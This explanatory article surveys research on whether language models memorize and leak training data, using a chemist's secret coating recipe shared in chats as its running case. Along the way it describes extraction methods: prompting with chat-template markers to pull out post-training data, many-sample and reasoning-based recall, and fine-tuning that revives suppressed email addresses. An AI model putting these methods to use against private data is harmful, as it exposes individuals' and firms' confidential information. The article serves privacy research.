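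A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist who worked on the study of Gemini and Grok, argued in September that the headline figure was invalid because of how Liu and colleagues calculated it. Cooper wrote in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that people preparing copyright lawsuits had been asking about their paper and wanted to cite it. Cooper accepts that the runs of hundreds of words are genuine extraction, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of memorized text.

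They count a word of the book as covered if it falls within any matching run of five or more words in any of the model's outputs. They drew 100 outputs for every passage, which Cooper estimates comes to about 100 times the length of the book. A model generating that much text will produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" whether or not it has memorized the book.

The prompts could also reveal part of the passage. Each summary was about half as long as its passage, followed the same order and included the characters' names. Liu and colleagues discarded any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt, but Cooper points out that a capable model could still take the names and events from a summary and happen to arrange them as the author did.

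Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, where any coverage must be a false positive. The paper did not include this check. It did report an experiment with fine-tuning on computer-generated stories and described the result as "near-zero extraction", but GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper argues that such a score can't be treated as almost nothing in a control and as extraction of a fifth of a book elsewhere.

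The version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* dated 6 November 2026 doesn't cite Cooper's note, but some of its figures bear on several of these points. One set groups the covered words by the length of the longest matching run they belong to. The table gives the results for models trained on Murakami and tested on other authors, where average coverage was 48.5 per cent. The last column multiplies each group's share of the covered words by that average.

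| Length of the matching run | Share of covered words | Approximate share of an average book |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 37% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 3% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 3% |

On average, only about 3 per cent of a book appeared in runs long enough to pass the usual standard comfortably, but some books were far above that average. GPT-4o produced 69 per cent of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, and 44 per cent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

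Liu and colleagues also compared the models' outputs for one book with the text of an unrelated book. Coverage averaged 11 per cent, which they treat as the level expected by chance. This comparison accounts for stock phrases but not for Cooper's point about the prompts, because a summary of one book supplies no names or events from another. They also report that summaries sharing more with the original passage did not lead to longer matches. That result is about the longest match for each passage, but Cooper is concerned about the short ones.

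The critique of the headline number is therefore correct, because a score of 85 per cent does not mean that a user could obtain 85 per cent of the book. Anyone trying to assemble the fragments would need a copy to put them in order. The long runs are still good evidence that these models hold large parts of some very popular books, and that a model can hold text it normally doesn't produce.

### A private document compared with a famous book

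Famous books seem to be easy to extract mainly because so many copies and quotations of them exist. Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage, with a correlation of 0.70. But Wei and colleagues found that popular and unpopular books were memorized to nearly the same degree when equal numbers of copies were inserted.

A model is very unlikely to reproduce a private document word for word if the document appears only once among trillions of tokens of pre-training text. The 8-billion-weight model did not measurably reproduce Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training text, which was a small fraction of the size of a commercial model's. Much larger models may need fewer copies to reproduce a passage, but a stranger would still have to prompt them with enough of its correct opening.

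The chemist's notes are more worrying because they would probably enter during post-training. They would be mixed with less other text, and the model would have little further training in which to forget them. Developers may also train on the same examples several times. The experiments on dilution and timing suggest that all of this raises the risk, although Wei and colleagues tested only pre-training and their results may not carry over exactly.

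She may also have created more copies than she realises. If she pasted the recipe into six chats while revising her report, the provider could have six examples that contain it. Removing exact duplicates might not catch them, since each draft would be worded a little differently. The number of copies also matters when a recipe leaks on the web. One that appears briefly on a single obscure page is close to the single-copy case, but if dozens of forums repost it, a model may be trained on it often enough to memorise it.

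## Can a model learn an idea without keeping the words?

A model can learn what a text conveys without being able to reproduce any of its sentences. Researchers have found this with invented facts and with real documents, mostly when the training data stated the same content in many different ways. So a later model might reveal the chemist's additive and temperature even if nobody could extract the text of her notes. But the same research suggests that one mention in a huge body of text is rarely enough for a model to learn the content.

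### Why a model can keep the content and lose the wording

Suppose the training data includes three passages about the coating. A lab report gives 143 degrees as the best temperature for the additive, an email reminds a colleague to set the oven to 143 before mixing it in, and a troubleshooting guide explains why 143 works and 150 does not. The passages share almost no phrases. Training on each one makes its wording slightly more likely, and the other two don't reinforce that wording. But all three strengthen the connection between the additive and 143. After enough passages like these, the model may strongly associate the additive with 143 without having memorized a complete sentence from any of them.

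Testing this requires facts that a model can't already know. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about each one in five styles, including news articles, corporate documents and blog posts. They also produced multiple-choice questions about the events and used only those that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. They then trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 per cent invented documents and 95 per cent ordinary web text. The models got better at answering the questions well before the strongest model could recite the ending of every document.

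Training on fact sheets, which listed the people, places and details of each event, had almost the opposite result. The model memorized most of the sheets but improved least on the questions, so a model can evidently store a text without being able to use the information in it. Part of the difference may be because there were fewer sheets than documents, so the model saw each sheet more often.

In one version of the experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out every document on one third of the events, yet the model's score on questions about those events rose nearly as much as its score on the others. The score may have risen because the model picked up the kind of detail that GPT-4o tends to invent, or because the stories overlapped. The researchers conclude that they can't cleanly separate learning the facts from learning the style.

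Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They took 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for the OLMo 2 models to have seen, and had another model rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of questions and answers. Before training on any of this, the 7-billion-weight model correctly answered 34.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the documents' facts. This rose to 37.2 per cent after training on the original documents, and to 42.3 per cent after training on the rewritten versions alone. The model trained on the rewritten versions had learned more of the content but less of the wording, since it gave exact phrases from the originals a lower probability than the model trained on the originals did.

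### How often leaks come out reworded

*Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models give out their fine-tuning data. The researchers gave each model the openings of 10,000 training texts and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the rest of the training set. The detector sorted matches into exact copies, paraphrases and "idea" matches, where the output condensed a training passage into fewer sentences or expanded it into more. The table shows the results for five models that other developers had fine-tuned and released.

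| What the model was fine-tuned to do | Exact copy | Paraphrase | "Idea" match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise news | 1.3% | 19.4% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Answer patients' medical questions | 0.1% | 16.0% | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Find answers in a passage | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Translate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label film reviews as positive or negative | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A test for exact copies would have missed nearly everything the medical model gave out. However, the detector assigned high confidence to only half of the paraphrases. It also flags some resemblances that have nothing to do with fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues ran the detector on T5, a small model, before fine-tuning T5 on news, it flagged matches for 14 per cent of the texts.

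The change after fine-tuning is therefore more informative than the total. For medical conversations, T5's rate rose from 1.6 to 8.3 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from paraphrases, and the rate of exact copying did not rise.

The detector identifies copied ideas by looking for passages that resemble each other, so it might miss an otherwise original answer that included the chemist's additive and temperature. These rates probably measure reworded text better than they measure the kind of ideas a company worries about leaking.

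### How a fact takes hold and fades

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked what a model learns from each mention of a fact. The researchers resumed pre-training partly trained OLMo models and inserted 120 invented passages, one of which described a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. In each step, the training program processes a batch of text and adjusts the weights. The researchers then measured the probability the models assigned to the correct endings of sentences about the passages.

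Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the correct endings jumped, then declined as training continued on other text. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases of them, and smallest for sentences that combined information from several parts of it. If the model trained on the passage again soon enough, the next jump started from a higher level.

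Let R be the share of the gain that remains after the last mention. Between t₁ and t₂ steps later, it changed by roughly:

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The constant a measures how fast the model forgets. Forgetting slows over time because it is logarithmic, so the model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

The gap between mentions therefore matters as well as their number. As a simplification, suppose each mention adds a gain g, and a share f of the accumulated total survives until the next mention. After many mentions, the total approaches g / (1 − f). If 90 per cent survives each gap, the total approaches ten times the gain from a single mention. If only 20 per cent survives, the limit is 1.25 times, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues suggest that facts whose mentions are too far apart fall below a "learnability threshold", which would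 explain why models know so little about obscure subjects.

Newer experiments suggest roughly how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, for a total of a billion tokens. Their model rarely learned facts it saw eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent as mentions increased from about 10 to 100. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on invented facts grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of mentions, so going from 10 to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. These models had 42.5 million and 360 million weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights gained more from each mention than one with 1 billion.

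It also helps if the subject appeared often in the model's earlier training data. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models that continued pre-training on new documents learned little or nothing about entities that had rarely appeared in their earlier data. By that logic, a model should learn something new about a common chemical more easily than about a project code name that was never in its training data.

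### Why restating a text teaches more than repeating it

Companies often want a model to learn the contents of a small private collection of documents, and have found this surprisingly difficult. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried it with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 39.5 per cent of four-choice questions about them before any further training, and slightly fewer after training on the texts themselves.

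They then had GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in each text and write new passages about how pairs and trios of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the originals. Training on them raised the score to 56.2 per cent. Letting the original model look up the texts while it answered gave 60.4 per cent, so training achieved most of the gain that retrieval did. Training on repeated rephrasings of the texts helped much less.

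A few rewritten versions of a text may not be enough for a model to learn its content. In *SPA* (2026), a model trained on five rewritten versions of each of 200 Wikipedia passages answered 58.2 per cent of questions about them correctly, and one trained on 27 versions of each did better.

Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helps when each training batch is small, but not consistently when batches are as large as in pre-training. Explaining the same content as a blog post or a textbook chapter helped at both sizes. The advantage was negligible in a model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size up to 32 billion, the largest they tested. The quality of the model that wrote the explanations made little difference.

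The variety of training examples also affects how well a model can use a fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Models trained repeatedly on the same statement could often recite it but failed to apply it, for example when asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Models trained on 24 varied examples were much better at applying the fact.

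O'Neill and colleagues then taught a model twenty facts in a row and tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly if it had learned every fact through repeated statements, and 46 per cent if it had learned them through varied examples. Old facts were more likely to survive if the later training used varied examples, while how the model had first learned them made no clear difference. A provider's subsequent training could therefore determine whether the chemist's recipe remains usable, even if that training has nothing to do with coatings.

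If her notes appear once in pre-training, the model becomes slightly more likely to connect the additive with 143 degrees, and most of that gain then fades. A hundred restatements in the provider's data would reach the top of the range in which Lu and Zhang's model learned most of its facts, but they would be spread much more thinly through trillions of tokens than through the one billion that model was trained on. In a small fine-tuning dataset they would be close together, and the model would probably learn the recipe.

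A hundred restatements could come about without anyone intending it. The chemist might ask for a report, a slide presentation, a safety sheet and a list of questions her boss is likely to ask. These are much like the rewritten versions that worked best for Lee and colleagues. Her coworkers might do the same. A developer could also have a model rewrite her chat many times to get more training data.

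### Secrets scattered over many chats

The chemist might try to protect the recipe by splitting it across chats, mentioning the additive in one, the oven temperature in another and the improvement in the coating's life in a third. Would a model trained on all three chats put the details together?

Under the right conditions, a model can learn an idea that its training data only implies. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that each gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code number. The trained model could name the hidden city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances in its prompt or reasoning step by step. In other tests, a model trained on individual coin flips could report that the coin was biased, and one trained on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical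 function could define the function. But the ability was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

Other research also gives mixed results on whether a model can combine facts it has learned. Yang and colleagues' model could compare an article about American dentistry with one about the film *Fight Club*, although none of its training passages discussed the two together. But they suggest that a model trained on a link between A and B and another between B and C may learn both and still not connect A with C. They think training on their generated passages works partly because the passages state such indirect links. Lee and colleagues tested questions that required a model to combine facts from a document. Training on repeated copies of the original documents raised the score only from 41.3 to 42.1 per cent, while training on the rewritten versions raised it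 to 50.9.

The Paris experiment had three features that a set of private chats may lack. Every statement used the same code number for the unknown city, so the model could link all the distances to it. There were many statements about that city. The model had also already learned a lot about Paris, so it only had to identify which familiar city fitted the distances.

If the chemist refers to "Project Heron" in every chat, the name could serve the same purpose as the code number. If she uses no common label, and the provider has separated the chats from her account, the model has no obvious basis for connecting a temperature in one chat with an additive in another. Splitting a secret across chats therefore probably lowers the risk, but using a consistent project name undoes some of the benefit.

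A model might also combine evidence from different users. Suppose chemists at thirty firms each describe one failed formulation in a chat. None of them has revealed a recipe, but the model might learn from the chats together which additives are worth trying. A newcomer to the industry could then benefit from those failures, though it would be hard to call this a leak of any one firm's secret.

### What open models reveal about their post-training data

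Chats typically enter during post-training, so it matters whether models retain data from that stage. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested models whose developers had published the post-training data. They used the special marker that chatbot software places before each user's message. The marker usually first appears in post-training data, and a model given only the marker will continue by writing a user's message of its own.

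They generated a million such texts with the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples the model was trained to imitate. Comparing the texts character by character turned up almost no matches. For example, one generated multiple-choice maths question had the same numbers and worked solution as a training example but different wrong answers. Its character similarity score was 0.70, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9.

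The researchers then used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The same pair scored 0.99. They conservatively estimated that comparing characters had missed at least nine tenths of the training data the model was giving out.

A close match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorization than an exact copy. A model that has learned to write typical maths questions will sometimes produce a question that resembles one of 939,000 examples, even if it never memorized that example. Still, when Barbero and colleagues trained another model on a filtered set of the generated texts, it performed about as well on most tests as a model trained on the real data.

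The researchers also tested a model trained through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word. During this training, the probability that the model would produce some of the questions rose from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to predict the questions.

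The method does not work directly on ChatGPT or Claude, since those services insert the marker themselves. It also tended to recover examples that resembled others in the training data, so it would be more likely to recover common requests than a one-off secret. Similarly, in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), memorization of emails and conversations seemed to come largely from duplicated text and standard templates. The paper's small fine-tuned models memorized between 0.015 per cent of ordinary web text and 4.6 per cent of emails from the energy company Enron.

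How a model is fine-tuned also matters. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) applied Zeng and colleagues' plagiarism test to models fine-tuned with LoRA and found almost no memorization. LoRA saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

### What ratings, rewards and practice tasks can carry

A reply that the model learns to imitate passes on the recipe itself, but other uses of a chat can pass on less.

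A thumbs up contains one bit of information, far too little to describe a recipe, so the risk depends on how the developer uses the text that goes with it. Some developers train a reward model, a separate model that reads a request and a reply and predicts how people would rate the reply. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. In that case, the recipe could reach the chatbot's weights only by affecting those scores, and there is little reason for a score about tidy formatting to depend on the recipe's figure of 143 degrees.

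Zeng and colleagues found indirect support for this. Fine-tuning T5 to label film reviews as positive or negative raised its memorization rate by only 0.02 percentage points. On a single set of clothing reviews, T5 memorized more when fine-tuned to summarise the reviews than when fine-tuned to label them. They argue that a label depends on a few key words in the text, while a summary draws on most of it.

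Other developers use direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a reward model. The training program takes two replies to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. If only the preferred reply contains the recipe, the model becomes more likely to give the recipe in answer to that request. If both replies contain it, much of the effect on the recipe cancels out.

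A model could also learn an idea through practice tasks. Suppose an engineer solves a difficult scheduling problem with a chatbot's help, and the developer turns the conversation into an exercise. The model gets her problem, and a program checks whether its answer is as good as hers. The model never reads her solution, but if one of its attempts uses the same method, training makes the model more likely to use that method again. It would have learned her idea from a reward, with none of her wording in the training text. This follows from how reinforcement learning works, but it doesn't show that any provider builds tasks from users' problems in this way.

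A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so the model has to find most of the idea itself. If there are 1,000 possible additives and 250 possible temperatures, a model guessing at random would need about 250,000 attempts on average to find the right pair. A model that knows chemistry would need fewer, but a laboratory would have to test each new coating. Software can check code and many mathematical answers in seconds, so developers are more likely to build pass-or-fail tasks from the work of programmers and mathematicians than from that of chemists.

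### Does a single mention leave anything usable?

The evidence mostly suggests that a model pre-trained on trillions of tokens won't learn a fact it sees once, so the chemist may have little to worry about from pre-training. Lu and Zhang's model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times in a billion tokens, and the experiments with controlled numbers of copies showed that memorization weakens as the amount of surrounding text grows. Even concentrated training on a single version of a text can fail to teach a model its contents, as Yang and colleagues found with their 265 articles and books.

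A small trace is also of little use to a competitor. Suppose the model initially gives the secret additive a probability of one in 1,000, and a single mention multiplies the odds by 1.65, a figure chosen for illustration. The probability rises to about one in 600, and nobody reading the answers would notice. If ten mentions each had the same effect and none of it faded between mentions, the probability would rise to about one in eight, and the additive would appear regularly in lists of suggestions.

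A model that can't answer questions about a fact may still retain some trace of it. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts that a model had learned through repeated statements but could no longer answer any questions about. Typically, the sentence stating the fact still had 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model lost the ability to recall old facts during fine-tuning, then recovered it as the same fine-tuning continued, without seeing those facts again. In both studies, however, the model had learned the facts properly before it lost them, and a fact mentioned only once in pre-training may never be learned that well.

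The sceptic's argument is weaker for post-training, where a single chat makes up a larger share of the data. It also depends on counting mentions correctly, since several employees may have discussed the same recipe in different ways. The largest models in these experiments had 32 billion weights. If bigger models continue to learn more from each mention, a number of mentions that is safe today may not be safe with a later model.

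## Will an ordinary question bring out what a model has stored?

An ordinary question often won't bring out what a model has stored. A model can hold a fact in its weights and still answer a question about it wrongly, especially if the fact is rare or the question looks unlike the text the model learned it from. Reasoning before answering brings out more, and so do repeated attempts. But a stranger who gets the chemist's recipe this way may be unable to tell it from the wrong suggestions around it.

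### Answers a model can pick out but not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much factual knowledge models store that doesn't appear in their answers. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they collected about 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing.

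They then scored every answer from the outside and from the inside. The outside scores used only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. For the inside score, they took the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question and a proposed answer, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the answer was right. For each question, they defined knowledge as:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

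One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's token probabilities ranked three of them correctly, so K was 0.375. The classifier ranked all eight correctly, so K was 1. The information was in the model, but someone who asked the question would almost always have got the wrong company.

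Across all questions, K was on average 40 per cent higher with the inside score than with the best outside score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

An ordinary user can't run this classifier because it needs access to the model's internals. It also can only pick out a correct answer that somebody has supplied. But asking the model whether a proposed answer was true, one of the outside scores that don't need that access, revealed more than the probability of producing the answer did. A competitor with a list of candidate additives might learn more by asking about each one than by asking for suggestions, though this is an inference from results on questions about things like authors and record labels.

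### Missing facts and failed recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that answers wrongly has usually failed to store the fact or failed to recall it. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without the article.

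The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3 per cent from the least visited pages and 84.6 per cent from the most visited.

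In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion weights to 23 per cent at 27 billion, but failures to recall stored facts became more common. A larger model may therefore store more facts that its users never see.

These storage rates don't apply to the chemist's notes. Other websites copy and quote even obscure Wikipedia articles, and developers probably give Wikipedia priority in their training data, so a model has many more chances to learn a fact from Wikipedia than one mentioned in a single chat. The finding about recall is more relevant to her, because it suggests that a model could store a recipe that is still hard to retrieve.

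### How much the prompt has to supply

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorize a text and still fail to answer most questions about it. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people until the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. A model trained on one biography per person answered 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly, while one trained on five per person, with varied wording and sentence order, answered 96.6 per cent.

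Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internals to find out why. In the models trained on single biographies, a person's employer could hardly be predicted from their name. It became predictable only just before the text named it, after the birthday, home town and university. These models had attached the fact to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. Models trained on varied biographies attached each fact directly to the name, so a question containing the name was enough to retrieve it.

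If the chemist's notes appear in only one form, retrieving the temperature may likewise depend on the sentences that lead up to it. But the result probably exaggerates the difficulty for a commercial model, because real training data describes many things in varied ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also made it easier to retrieve facts about people with only one biography.

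Prompts can also give away so much of the answer that a model can produce it without having memorised it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), Luo, Chen and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' training data, in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded each address or number. The largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers.

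In the successful cases, the prompt usually contained most of the answer. For example, it might give a person's name just before an email address built from that name, or a phone number that differed from the fax number by only a digit or two. When less than half of the answer overlapped with the prompt, the success rate fell close to zero. When the prompt gave only a person's details and asked for their email address, the model gave few correct answers. Most of those were Gmail addresses that followed a common pattern, which the model could also guess for people outside its training data.

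Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how much personal data models leak. This seems right for predictable addresses, but a model may have memorized some of the answers that the prompt made easy, and the test can't distinguish recalling an answer from inferring it from the prompt. They tested only pre-training. The result is mildly reassuring for the chemist because her firm's name contains no hint of the additive, so a stranger who asked about the firm would need the model to recall the connection.

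The evidence on wording is less consistent. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, rewrote 100 exam questions to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent, with drops of 19.8 points in law and ethics. GPT-4o didn't get worse, while two other models lost 14.6 points each. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was small, GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and the paper's breakdown by subject implies an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.

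Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings of them, possibly because the rephrasings generally kept the names that identify a fact. If so, someone who asks about "the zinc compound in the marine primer" may be about as likely to retrieve the fact as someone who uses the chemist's exact sentence, and more likely than someone who asks about "the ingredient that helps with rust".

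### The reversal curse

A model may not be able to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the model learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They wrote each fact in 30 ways but always put the name first. The model produced the right description from a name 50 per cent of the time, but it never produced the right name from a description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. For facts taught with the description first, accuracy was 96.7 per cent in the trained order and 0.1 per cent in the reverse order.

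The problem also seems to affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling the fact from the weights.

Newer models do better. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well or better in reverse, so they could recognise answers that they had trouble producing.

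Training on both orders also helps, and it largely removed the difference in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success in reverse from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that even models trained to answer in both directions store each direction separately. A well-known fact will usually appear in both orders in the training data, while a secret mentioned in a single chat may appear in only one.

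### How reasoning helps a model remember

Many chatbots now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps with simple factual questions that require no deduction, as well as with mathematics. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models designed for it recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts the models had not stored, the figure was at most 20 per cent. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. It reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

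In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues identified two reasons for this. First, reasoning gives the model extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. Second, recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning turned off when the researchers supplied the facts it had listed, leaving out the answer.

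Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer if it invents facts in the process. Gemini answered 41.4 per cent of the hard questions correctly when every fact it recalled while reasoning was correct, and 26.4 per cent when it invented at least one. Some of this gap arises because harder questions produce more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

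Developers can train models to recall better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded a 20-billion-weight model for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1 to 70 per cent on new trivia questions, and from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on questions that people had typed into Google. An instruction to think step by step, which any user can add, raised recall by less than one percentage point on average in models that already reasoned. The training result suggests that a provider could make an old secret easier to recall by training the model to answer questions better, without training on the secret again.

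### The chemist's recipe and three prompts

The strongest cue is the opening of the chemist's notes. If a stranger knows it and types it, the model may continue with the correct recipe even if it couldn't answer any question about it, because the same sentences preceded the recipe in training.

A competitor who asks a model what her firm is working on gives it only the firm's name. Even if de-identification has left that name in the training text, it may come after the recipe, because people often put their employer in a signature at the end of a document. In that case, the model would have to go from the firm back to the recipe, which the reversal curse suggests it would struggle to do.

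Someone who asks how to make a coating last longer can be helped by the recipe even if the model hasn't stored who owns it. The order of the stored text may also help them. People usually bring a problem to a chatbot and end up with a solution, so a conversation in which the chemist asks how to improve the coating and arrives at the additive follows the same order as the stranger's question. Her notes would be harder to bring out with that question if they began with the additive and mentioned the longer life only at the end.

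The stranger may also unknowingly supply many of the same cues. A hobbyist asking about garden furniture would supply few of them, but an engineer at a rival firm may use the same resin on the same steel and describe the same blistering after 500 hours in salt spray. The more closely the engineer's problem matches the chemist's, the more the prompt resembles the text from which the model learned the recipe. If the model reasons before answering, it may also list related additives and curing methods that lead it to the secret one.

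A question about the problem may therefore bring out the recipe even when a question about its owner does not, and her competitors are the people most likely to get it this way. This is an inference from experiments that used invented celebrities, biographies and Wikipedia facts, not recipes from private chats. The model could also still give a textbook answer instead of the recipe.

### Many attempts and many agents

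A person who asks once sees only one of the model's possible answers. A company might have thousands of agents, which are AI systems that work on a task over many steps, look for a better coating. If each agent had a one-in-5,000 chance of suggesting the secret recipe, 10,000 independent agents would have about an 86 per cent chance of suggesting it at least once.

But real attempts aren't fully independent, and some answers are too unlikely for repetition to help. In the *Inside-Out* experiment, a model got 56 per cent of the questions wrong in all 1,000 attempts, including some for which the classifier could pick out the correct answer perfectly.

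Agents may do better than someone who repeats the same question, because their prompts differ. One might start from corrosion, another from curing temperatures and a third from a list of failed additives, and any of these might be the cue that brings out the stored material. Gekhman and colleagues found that the advantage from reasoning often grew with the number of attempts, up to the 100 they tested, so reasoning and repeated attempts can reinforce each other.

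Agents can also pass on what they find. If one writes the recipe into a shared file, the others read it as part of their prompt and no longer need to recall it from the weights. They can then reason in either direction between the additive and its effect, since the reversal curse doesn't apply to facts in the prompt. A team of agents working on a better coating could therefore bring out the chemist's secret by accident.

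### How later training can revive a fact

Further training can bring back facts that a model has stopped producing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sleeping Secrets* with six small models. They trained the models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the energy company Enron, then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the pairs harder to recall. One of the models, GPT-2 Medium, could then produce 42 of 100 test addresses.

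The researchers next had the model guess addresses, and fine-tuned it on the 50 guesses to which it assigned the highest probability. The model could then produce 63 of the test addresses. Across the six models, this method added between 6 and 21 addresses. The effect persisted when the fine-tuning used only people who were absent from the original data. GPT-2 Medium then produced about 57 test addresses, although none of its guesses contained one.

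To test whether the model was remembering the addresses or had just learned to guess better, Li and colleagues applied the same weight changes to a matching model that had never seen the test pairs. That model produced 13 correct addresses both before and after the changes, so the gain depended on what the original model had seen earlier. Practising a type of question can make a model better at recalling old answers to that type of question, even if the practice material contains none of those answers.

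The effect has limits that matter for the chemist. It weakened sharply when the researchers paired names with random answers, presumably because a random answer can't be guessed from a name the way an email address often can. A firm's name and its secret additive are more like one of these random pairs. The effect also nearly disappeared when the researchers had trained the model to suppress the facts. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

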